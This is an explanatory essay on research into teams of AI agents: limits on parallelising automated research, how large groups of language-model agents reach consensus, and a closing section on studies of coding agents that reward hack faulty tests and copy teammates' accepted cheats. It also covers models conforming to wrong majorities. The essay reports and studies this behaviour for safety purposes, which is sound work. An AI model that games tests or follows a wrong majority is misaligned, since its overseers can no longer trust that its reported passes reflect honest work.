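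Amdahl's law shows how the symmetry between shrinking and expanding a team can fail. If 5 per cent of the work is sequential, cutting a team from 100 researchers to 10 makes it about 59 per cent slower, but expanding it to 1,000 makes it only 17 per cent faster. Extrapolating from the cut would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of the expansion.

Laboratories could plausibly be near the point where adding researchers barely speeds up research, because they have a reason to keep hiring until one more person adds little to what the others can do with the available chips. But human researchers are expensive and good ones are scarce, so laboratories may stop hiring long before they run out of useful work. Much cheaper automated researchers would let them add more, though nobody knows how many they could add before research stopped speeding up.

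The thought experiment is more convincing about the effect of faster researchers than of more researchers. Thoughts that must come one after another cannot be divided among ten researchers, but one researcher who thinks ten times as fast can have them in a tenth of the time. Faster agents therefore shorten even the sequential part of a project, as long as that part is thinking rather than waiting for a training run. A commenter on the post accepted its argument from symmetry but still expected strongly diminishing returns, because discovery often depends on conceptual bottlenecks that are hard to divide among people. Faster thinking may get a good enough agent through such a bottleneck, but may only make a weaker one fail sooner.

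### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

The economist Phil Trammell thinks the usual models of an intelligence explosion leave out the difficulty of dividing research among researchers (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). A company can double its output by building a second, identical factory, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one. Extra researchers help only if someone can give them different tasks and combine the results.

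Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory's robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for such simulators and anything else that helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work, such as software for managing teams of agents.

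In his model, the amount of effective research equals either the raw research input, such as the number of automated researchers, or the amount of input that existing parallelisation technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory can run 10 million researchers but can find useful, separate work for only 50,000, another 10 million will not speed it up. Researchers can raise this limit, but their work on raising it faces a limit of the same kind.

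Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the conventional forecast still holds. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once, but progress will not keep accelerating.

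The differences can be large even when the rates of improvement are close. The table uses Chan and colleagues' equation, with their values for λ and β, and adds a ceiling like Trammell's that is assumed to limit research from the start.

| Growth in the number of researchers a laboratory can use, each time software quality doubles | Effect on progress | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
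| 2-fold or more | Accelerates as in the conventional model | About 17 months |
| 1.74-fold | Accelerates more slowly | About 55 months |
| 1.65-fold | Continues at a constant rate | Never |

Below 1.65-fold, progress would slow down. In the middle case progress would accelerate only gradually, because software would have to become about a billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, compared with about 360 times better in the first case. Software might well reach physical limits before then. The exact figures matter less than how sensitive they are to something nobody has measured. Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually kept up in the past, and that a shortage of researchers has been the more important limit. That may no longer be true once the number of researchers can grow a hundredfold in a year or two.

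However many chips a laboratory has, it cannot run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. Trammell shows why with a model that has 10 trillion adjustable numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Just storing them with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to run experiments in sequence, using the results of some to decide which others are worth running.

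Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in several ways. A new copy of an agent can start with everything an existing copy knows, whereas a new employee needs years of education and then has to learn how the laboratory works. Agents can share code and complete records of their experiments. They will presumably not leave to found a rival company and take their knowledge with them. Trammell expects the change from human to machine researchers to bring a large, one-off increase in the number that can usefully work together.

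The same similarity makes copies less useful to one another. They tend to favour the same approaches and overlook the same possibilities, so adding more copies soon stops helping, just as adding forecasters does when their errors are correlated. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of a model as clever as Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr made together. Bohr argued with Einstein about the theory for decades, but a hundred people who shared Einstein's objections to it might not have challenged them.

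He thinks this weakness need not last. Neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so with enough investment developers might create teams of agents whose thinking varies more than people's does. Greater variety would, however, reduce the advantage in coordination, because an agent with its own training and way of working cannot simply take over where another stopped. The best team would probably contain many copies of each of several quite different researchers.

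### Naam on speed and intelligence

Naam argues against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that adding agents mostly increases speed. A large team can finish many problems sooner than a small one, but its advantage on harder problems tends to shrink quickly as the team grows, and may disappear. He expects sustained self-improvement to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, and he doubts that even a billion copies of today's models could make them. His argument is close to Bostrom's distinction between collective and quality superintelligence, but Naam supports it with measurements.

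Searching more widely for research ideas can bring little benefit. Suppose that agents propose ideas whose value varies like people's heights, with most near the average and very few far above it, and that the laboratory can tell which idea is best. The best of 100 ideas will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9, so ten thousand times as many ideas give roughly twice the advantage. A better model that raises the average idea by 2.5 standard deviations would achieve about as much with 100 attempts as the old one with a million. A wide search is more useful if a few ideas are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one, as some in AI research have been, because it may be the only way to find them.

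Naam compares experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then for a billion. He measures each curve in units of its own gain from one agent to ten. The experimental curves rise far more slowly, which fits the controlled comparisons of small teams. But the gap at a billion agents depends heavily on how one extends the curves. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount in an experiment, while a model assumes that progress grows with the square root of their number, then at 100 agents the experiment has gained 2 units and the model about 4. At a billion, the experiment would have gained 9 units and the model about 14,600, and almost all of that difference lies beyond the range anyone has measured.

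The two kinds of curve may also measure different things. If an experiment records the share of problems a team solves, its curve must level off near 100 per cent, however capable the team becomes. The models concern the pace of research, which has no such maximum. A fair comparison would need tasks on which a better team can always get a better result.

OpenAI's 124-fold increase in tokens, which Naam also relies on, is even weaker evidence about what a larger team can do. The company did not hold its chips, methods or kinds of experiment constant as it added agents, so a shortage of chips could explain the small rise in experiments just as well as poor teamwork. The reason matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to buy chips or pay for better coordination, though it may matter little for forecasting how fast the laboratory will progress. In his earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence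 explosion"?* (2026), Naam argued that diminishing returns affect every stage of self-improvement, and tentatively estimated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's post on his blog, found the argument interesting but was not sure how much it mattered, because the models themselves are improving steadily and fast, with or without large groups of agents. If next year's model can solve a problem alone, it matters little that a million copies of this year's could not. Trammell similarly lists other ways automation could speed up research, including agents that develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue. In a later post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Smith doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on such an explosion.

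Smith also mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large group of agents. It is the best available example of a group solving a very hard problem. Whether it counts against Naam depends on what the group contributed. If one agent would have found the same proof after a few years, the other agents only sped up the work. But a mathematician who gets an answer in a week instead of a century may not care whether the group was more capable than one agent or just faster.

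Naam says that he has less experimental data than he would like, that the returns from extra agents may improve, and that people should revise his conclusion as evidence comes in. Agents that train together, like those in Jha and colleagues' maze, are one reason to expect some improvement. On present evidence, he seems right about today's agents, but a forecast for a billion future ones requires measuring how quickly the returns from extra agents are changing.

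### The NanoGPT experiment

Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure how much research speeds up with more automated researchers. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. He suggests improving the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers already compete to train as quickly as possible. Results are easy to check, and a better team can keep reducing the training time.

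For example, groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents could each start from the same program and work on it for a week. The researchers would look for the group size at which new agents mostly repeat others' work, or at which the effort of coordinating them cancels out what they add. They could then test whether better tools for dividing the work increase that size. Repeating the experiment every few months with new models and tools would show how quickly the size is growing, a figure that forecasts of an intelligence explosion lack.

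The main difficulty is telling apart two reasons why a group of 1,000 automated researchers might do little better than a group of 100. Its members may get in one another's way, or the easy improvements may have run out, leaving only ones that are hard for anybody. One test would be to let the group of 100 work for ten weeks, so that it does as much work as the 1,000 do in one. If the smaller group gets much further, there were still improvements to find, and the larger group was failing to find them in parallel. If both stop at about the same point, dividing the work was not what held the larger group back.

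The researchers would also have to decide how to share out the chips. If every agent has its own, the experiment measures the limits of coordination. If all the groups share a fixed number, the experiment is more like a real laboratory, but a shortage of chips could explain a disappointing result. Running both versions would be expensive, though probably not for a company whose median researcher already uses $2,400 of AI a day.

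In the paper that sets out his model in full, Trammell suggests using the history of improvements to NanoGPT as an easier source of evidence. If each improvement works about as well without the others, many people could have found them at the same time. If the tenth is useful only after the first nine, they probably had to come in order, and a laboratory with ten times as many researchers would still have had to find them one at a time.

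## A thousand agents reaching agreement: predicting a group from one measured number

When the agents in a group only choose between two options after seeing what the others have chosen, one number describing how a single agent responds is enough to predict whether they will all agree. Nobody can yet forecast how fast a laboratory with a million agents would work, because that depends on how the agents affect one another over months of varied tasks.

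### Choosing between k and z

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025), later published in *Science Advances* (2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied ten language models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Each group consists of copies of one model. Half the agents start with the option "k" and half with "z", both meaningless letters. At each step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and prompts it to choose which option to support.

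The instructions to each agent describe the others as its friends, but include no request to agree with them and no reward for doing so. The agents have no memory, and the list each one sees omits its own earlier choice, so its answer can depend only on the others' current choices. The researchers used letters to name the two options because models are strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". Even letters produced slight biases, so the program kept swapping the two names at random to stop a bias toward "k" from always helping the same side.

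In groups of 50, where each agent answered about ten times, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B moved towards agreement but did not reach it in time. In another test, the researchers started with 150 copies of Llama 3 70B and split any group that failed to agree, putting the supporters of each option into a separate group. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 did so quickly.

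### The majority force

Let *m* be the lead of one option, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the number of agents. If 30 of 50 agents support k and 20 support z, k has a lead of 0.2. The probability that the next agent chooses k is approximately

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*bm*) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *b* is the majority force, which measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If *b* is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. If *b* is very large, it joins the majority however small the lead. With *b* = 2 and a lead of 0.2, tanh(0.4) is 0.38, so the agent joins the majority with a probability of 0.69. The formula fitted every model well except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities.

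On average, the lead grows if this probability is higher than the majority's present share and shrinks if it is lower. In the example, k has 60 per cent of the agents and the probability is 69 per cent, so the lead grows. With *b* = 0.5 the probability would be 55 per cent, and the lead would shrink. For small leads tanh(*bm*) is almost equal to *bm*, so the dividing line is *b* = 1. Below it the group hovers around an even split, while above it any small lead that arises by chance tends to grow until *m* = tanh(*bm*). For *b* = 2 this happens at *m* ≈ 0.96.

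The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the average of all the others, not with particular neighbours. Physicists call this a mean-field model. Heat makes the atoms point at random, so a larger *b* corresponds to a lower temperature. When a hot magnet cools past a critical point, its atoms begin to line up, and the corresponding point for agents is *b* = 1. The likeness is purely mathematical, but it allowed De Marzo and colleagues to use results that physicists had already worked out.

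Because the agents have no memory, a researcher could measure *b* by showing a single agent many invented lists and counting its answers, and then calculate, without running the group, how large a majority it will settle on. The size of the majority is therefore not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had to observe many real teams before they could predict how well other teams would score.

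### Nearly everyone, or everyone

A lead of 0.96 means that about 98 per cent of the agents agree. In a group of 50, that leaves one dissenter on average, which will probably join the majority the next time the program prompts it. In a group of 1,000, it leaves about 21, and they are unlikely to all join the majority at the same time, because other agents keep leaving it.

A rough calculation shows how strong the majority force *b* must be for full agreement. An agent that sees everyone else on one side still picks the other option with probability of about e^(−2*b*), which is 1.8 per cent when *b* = 2. A group of *N* agents near agreement therefore has about *N*e^(−2*b*) dissenters at any time. This falls below one when *b* exceeds (ln *N*)/2, where ln is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues get the same approximate threshold by calculating how much the lead fluctuates.

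The threshold is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000, so with *b* = 2 the smaller group should agree completely and the larger one should not. The boundary is gradual. According to the formula, a group of 50 that has settled down is unanimous about a third of the time, so it will reach full agreement fairly soon, but a group of 1,000 is unanimous less than a millionth of the time. The time needed to reach full agreement grows with the logarithm of the group's size when *b* is above the threshold, and exponentially when it is below.

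This higher threshold matters only if the group needs unanimity. If 1,000 agents have to pick a format for exchanging files, 21 using the wrong one could cause a lot of trouble, but 979 votes are more than enough to choose a project name.

### Long lists and size limits

Even if *b* stayed the same as a group grew, the threshold would eventually exceed it. For *b* = 2 this happens at about 55 agents. In most of the models *b* also fell as the group grew, so they reached their limits at smaller sizes. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

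All four models date from 2024. The direct evidence for the largest groups is also thin, because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo's route to agreement with 1,000 agents only once. They describe group-size limits like these as superhuman because informal human groups tend to break up beyond about 200 people. But Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only saw lists of choices. No people played the game, and a person with a pencil could also find the majority in a list of 1,000 letters and join it.

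To test whether *b* falls in larger groups because the models lose count, De Marzo and colleagues asked them which letter was more common in a list. Even weak models did well with 501 letters, so the researchers concluded that the decline had to do with the social nature of the question. Itkin (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*. He found that models still followed a large majority in a long list but became worse at noticing a narrow one. When he added the totals for each option to GPT-4o's instructions, the decline disappeared.

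GPT-4o also did well in Itkin's version of the counting test. The two sets of results are compatible if the model can count a list when asked to, but does not count it carefully when asked which option to support. If so, the size limit comes from how the agents read the list rather than how they influence one another, and a programmer can remove it by adding one sentence to the prompt.

Itkin's own size limits are much higher than the original ones, but the two measure different things. He sets the limit at the size where *b* falls to 1 and the group can no longer maintain a majority, whereas De Marzo and colleagues set it where the group can no longer agree completely.

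| Model | Largest group that agrees fully (De Marzo and colleagues) | Largest group that keeps a majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 | About 1,600, for the later Llama 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | No limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | No limit |

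DeepSeek has "no limit" only in the sense that its majority force stays at about 1.9 at every group size, so about 97 per cent of even a million agents should end up on one side. By the stricter standard, its limit would be only about 45 agents. Itkin also acknowledges that his method overestimates *b* in small groups, and he does not claim that his figures match the earlier ones.

Newer models seem to have lost the weakness. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested three of them in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As the groups grew, *b* stayed about the same or rose slightly.

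The measured number, *b*, depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the model. When the original researchers tried five wordings, two of the wordings gave Llama 3 70B a response curve of quite a different shape. The most advanced models' curves changed less. A group forecast should therefore use a *b* measured with the exact instructions the agents will receive and with lists as long as the ones they will see.

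### One signal or many

Itkin mainly wants to know when such shortcuts work. Simulating a society of language-model agents is expensive, so he replaces each agent with a formula that has between two and twelve adjustable numbers. He fits the formula to a few hundred or a few thousand of the model's answers, which costs a few dollars, and then simulates a society of any size on a laptop. The reliability of the result depends mostly on what each agent sees.

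Suppose 10,000 households are deciding whether to buy a car. If they all react to the same published inflation rate, their individual quirks largely cancel out. The error in a forecast of the group's behaviour shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so a hundred times as many households give a tenth of the error. Suppose instead that the households live in ten towns, each with its own rumour about prices. Everyone in a town is misled in the same direction, so adding households to those towns does not help, although adding towns would. Adding forecasters with correlated errors fails for the same reason. Itkin found that he could correct the forecast by modelling each community separately.

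A group is hardest to predict when each agent reacts only to its own neighbours, because the error then depends on who is connected to whom and may grow with the size of the group. De Marzo's agents were an easy case because they all saw practically the same list. Coding agents that pick up rule-breaking from their neighbours are closer to the hardest case.

The shape of the agents' response also matters. Itkin used DeepSeek's decisions in a simulated economy where each household chooses how much to spend and whether to work. He gave each agent its own slightly wrong version of a common signal. Spending rose almost in a straight line with the signal, so agents that saw a value that was too high offset those that saw one that was too low. He calculated that the forecast would keep improving as agents were added, up to about 25,000.

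In this case, willingness to work rose with the signal and then levelled off, and the forecast stopped improving at about 29 agents. Its error stayed at 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 100 agents to 3,200. To see why, suppose 60 per cent of agents work when they see a signal of 5, 90 per cent when they see 10, and 94 per cent when they see 15. If half of them see 5 and half see 15, the average signal is 10, so a forecast based on the average would be that 90 per cent work. The true figure is 77 per cent, and adding more agents would not bring it closer to 90.

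Itkin had written down five predictions for each kind of decision. All five held for spending, but two failed for work. He found the explanation only afterwards, but it accounts for the size of the error without further adjustment, which makes it more convincing than most after-the-fact explanations. He then repeated the test with thirteen sets of answers from models by five companies, and the main predictions held in twelve. However, he admits that outsiders cannot confirm whether the predictions or the results came first, because he stored them in the same place at the same time.

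### Which option wins

The majority-force law predicts how large the majority will be but not which option it will support. When the options are meaningless and the group starts evenly split, luck decides. Most real choices are not like that, so in their follow-up De Marzo and colleagues gave nine models 100 pairs of meaningful options, from tea and coffee to renewable energy and fossil fuels. They added a number *h* for the model's own preference:

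*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*b*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

A preference of *h* has the same effect on an agent as an extra lead of *h*. With *b* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group picks the option it prefers 60 per cent of the time, and that option will usually win. But if the other option starts with clearly more than 60 per cent of the group, the majority outweighs the preference, and the group settles on the option its members like less and can stay there for a very long time. With *b* = 2, the preferred option is sure to win from any starting point only if *h* is above about 0.27.

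In groups of 50, Gemma 3 27B always settled on renewable energy, even when nearly all the agents began with fossil fuels. For more than 60 per cent of the pairs, however, the formula implied that a large enough starting majority could persist despite this model's preference, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers tested this on 20 pairs for each model, starting groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the less popular side. The formula correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would switch. A temporary outside influence can therefore change what a group supports, and the change can last long after the influence ends.

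So two numbers and the starting split are enough to forecast the winner in this game, except near the tipping point, where luck still matters. Other games require far more information. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents met in random pairs and earned points if they both chose the same word from a choice of two. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, which allows 1,365 different memories. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose each word given each of these memories.

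They used these measurements to simulate groups of many sizes. GPT-4o had no preference between one pair of words before its first meeting, but the same word won in 60 per cent of groups of three, 72 per cent of groups of ten, 98 per cent of groups of a hundred and almost all groups of a thousand. With another pair, Llama agents initially favoured one word, but groups of six or more came to favour the other.

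Testing only an agent's first choice would have missed the first result and predicted the opposite of the second. But a mean-field model built from all 1,365 responses predicted what large groups would do, including the few cases where they never agreed. Tests of single agents can therefore be enough to predict a group, as long as they cover the situations the agents will meet in it. Covering them all is easy with two words and a memory of five meetings, but an agent that reads long messages from its colleagues can face far more situations than anyone could test.

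### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Interviewed in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo warns against reading too much into the original experiment. He calls majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". Agents that build software together must also divide the work, find out what the others know, and notice when the majority is wrong.

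They may be bad at the last of these. Dolan describes another study by De Marzo's group, modelled on the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Models had to pick, for instance, which of two lines was as long as a third. They were always right when tested alone. When the researchers told them that a group had chosen the other line, they began to choose it too, and did so more often if the group was described as scientists or judges than as children. So the strong majority force that helps agents settle on a meeting time can also spread a mistake.

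The law also assumes that every agent answers when its turn comes. It could not have predicted the lack of replies on Moltbook, the social network for agents, because *b* describes only how an agent chooses once it has decided to take part.

### Three bots among twenty players

People remember earlier rounds, get bored, and differ from one another far more than copies of a model do. That makes a mixed group harder to predict from one number, but experiments show some regularities. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes the best-known experiment, which involved 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. The players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched, and each could see only their own neighbours. In 30 sessions people held all the positions, and in the other 200 simple programs,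 or bots, held three of them. Each person received two dollars and a bonus of up to three dollars that shrank as the group took longer.

Shirado and Christakis report that bots cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 per cent when they sat in central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random. The bots helped most with hard puzzles. Groups get stuck in this game when each player has made the best choice available, given their neighbours' colours, but a conflict remains somewhere. Someone then has to make a move that looks worse for the moment. Players are reluctant to do this, but a bot's random move can free the group. The bots also changed how people played with one another, so players with no bot next to them also benefited.

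A little randomness helps here because the group has to get out of arrangements that are nearly right, whereas in De Marzo's game it only delays agreement. Someone who tested one of these bots alone would see a mediocre player that sometimes makes pointless moves, and would probably leave it off the team.

In the more recent *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and language-model agents into groups of 24 and varied the share of agents. In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs, and each wrote a description of the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. At the end, the researchers measured how similar all the descriptions in the group had become.

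| Agents among the 24 members | Similarity of the final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

Adding a few agents increased agreement, adding more reduced it, and a large majority of agents restored it. Groups with three agents tended to describe the shape as something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups with eighteen listed triangles and squares, and the people in them were less happy with the description they ended up using. The agents started out with similar wording and changed it less than people did, so people did most of the adapting once there were enough agents. When the researchers replaced the eight agents with copies of a weaker model, which could not keep its wording steady, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

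Chen and colleagues conclude that nobody could have anticipated these effects from the properties of any individual model. That goes further than their evidence, because they did not try to forecast the effects. They could have measured how people and agents each revise a description after seeing different partners' descriptions, and then simulated the mixed groups, as Flint and colleagues did with agents. Measuring people this way would take much more work, since nobody can reset a person's memory and ask again.

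The pattern also needs replication. The comparison of who adapted to whom seems to rest on one group for each proportion of agents. Because members of a group influence one another, 24 members are not 24 independent observations, and another group with the same mix might have behaved differently. All the agents came from one family of models.

It is unclear whether people resist agents in general. Chen's participants were less willing to adopt a description if they thought its author was an AI, except in groups with a large majority of agents. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports no significant difference in how readily people followed a majority of human advisers and a majority of AI advisers. If that holds more widely, a single response curve might describe responses to both kinds of adviser, which would make mixed groups easier to predict.

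Theorists have proposed simpler relationships between the share of machines in a group and the group's success. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) predicts that performance rises and then falls as the share of AI members increases, and calls for experiments to test this. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) derive a similar curve for cooperation from a mathematical model. In their main example, people who copy successful neighbours cooperate most when bots hold 40 to 50 per cent of the positions. Even bots that neither reward nor punish anyone help, because they separate cooperators from people who would exploit them, but too many bots also separate cooperators from one another. Chen's groups, by contrast, agreed least when agents made up roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the members. Cooperating is different from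 using the same words, so the two results are compatible, but they make it unlikely that one share of machines is best for every kind of group.

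## Cheating in teams of coding agents: behaviour that tests of single agents missed

Agents that follow a majority can also follow one another into breaking rules. Coding agents sometimes reward hack, which means they earn a passing score by exploiting flaws in how their work is graded. Developers mostly test for this in single agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) tested what happens when agents can see their teammates' work. He ran 17 experiments with six commercial models, and wrote down the design and predictions for each experiment beforehand. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked.

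### A test that no honest program can pass

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. Suppose the job is to write a program that adds two numbers, and one test expects 2 + 3 to equal 6. A correct program would fail that test, but an agent could pass it by adding a line that returns 6 for those two numbers. The instructions forbade such tricks and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

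Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program usually labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Because correct code always failed those tests, almost the only way to get "accepted" was to cheat.

Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work.

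The contrast between 94 and 4 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because teams were not randomly assigned to have one in their record. Suppose that 60 per cent of agents cheat without encouragement on half the problems, and 2 per cent do on the other half. After one round, a team of four would have no cheats in its record about 3 per cent of the time on the first half and 92 per cent of the time on the second. Nearly all the clean records would then come from problems on which few agents would have cheated anyway.

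Vaid avoided this difficulty in another experiment by planting the records himself, so that he controlled how many accepted cheats each agent saw:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One accepted cheat greatly increased cheating by all three models, and two more increased it much less. But gpt-5.6-luna started at a cheating rate of 44 per cent in this experiment, far above its 7 per cent when working alone.

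### One sentence about acceptance

In the first round of the team experiment, 133 of 408 agents cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions and left the record empty, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

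Being in a team therefore did not cause the first cheats. The sentence was true, did not mention cheating, and came with a rule against cheating, but many agents seem to have taken it as a sign of what really counted. The rise from 7 to 94 per cent combines two effects. For this model, the sentence raised cheating from about 6 per cent to 44, and an accepted cheat raised it from 44 to 96. The single-agent test failed partly because it gave the agent different instructions, which a developer could easily correct.

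### Permission and method

Vaid considers two explanations for the effect of an accepted cheat. It may act as permission, by showing agents what the system tolerates. It may also supply a method, by showing them code that passes a test every honest attempt has failed. Results from several of his experiments on gpt-5.6-luna help to separate them:

| | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
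|---|---|---|
| No mention of acceptance | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Instructions include the acceptance sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%), with the cheat also labelled "accepted" |

Many agents evidently needed no example, since 44 per cent cheated after reading only the sentence. After seeing an unlabelled cheat, 64 per cent cheated, so official approval wasn't necessary for many of them either. But the 64 per cent figure does not isolate the effect of seeing the method, because an agent may take a teammate's behaviour as a sign that cheating is all right, whatever the label.

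Changing the label on the same cheat gives a cleaner test of whether agents cheat because they have seen a method or because they have seen it allowed. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, which suggests that the method alone does not explain the cheating. Another result suggests that permission alone does not explain it either. In one experiment an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed cheat cheated themselves.

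Showing a working cheat to agents working alone raised the number that cheated only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. This result is hard to interpret because the example itself may have been unconvincing. In a separate comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters.

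Agents often mentioned that the cheat had been accepted when explaining their decisions, but a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Vaid therefore also measured activity inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent with explicit permission to cheat. Agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. Most of the increase therefore came from seeing the cheat at all. The evidence that the label adds anything is weak, because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

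Permission and method both seem to matter. Making sure that the system never accepts a cheat would address concerns about permission, but addressing concerns about method would also mean deleting rejected cheats from the record, which Vaid suggests testing.

### Warnings from honest agents

Agents who can see how to cheat often don't do it after a warning, even though the warning leaves the cheat visible. With an unlabelled cheat in the record, a teammate's message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, where one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

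Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. After that, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. An official note that the test was faulty roughly halved the cheating rate for gpt-4.1 and gpt-5.6-terra, but only reduced it from 95 to 81 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna.

Seeing an accepted cheat could make agents more likely to cheat on later problems. When agents were given a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent if they had seen an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, and the rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

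### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code, which failed the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later, but it reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Cheating spread somewhat further in networks with random links than in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours are also one another's neighbours, but there were too few networks to be confident of this.

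The planted cheater had only six neighbours, but 11 per cent of the 191 agents free to choose in each network is about 21, so most of the early cheats must have arisen separately. A follow-up experiment suggests that honest agents could encourage cheating by failing where others could see them. When agents could see six honest teammates fail the test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

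All 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule, even though their networks also contained a planted cheater. Perhaps the cheat was harder to write or the fault easier to notice. Someone who had studied only the first problem would have expected hundreds of cheats.

### Which models copy

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had noticed the fault and still did not cheat. With 0 cheats in 84 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

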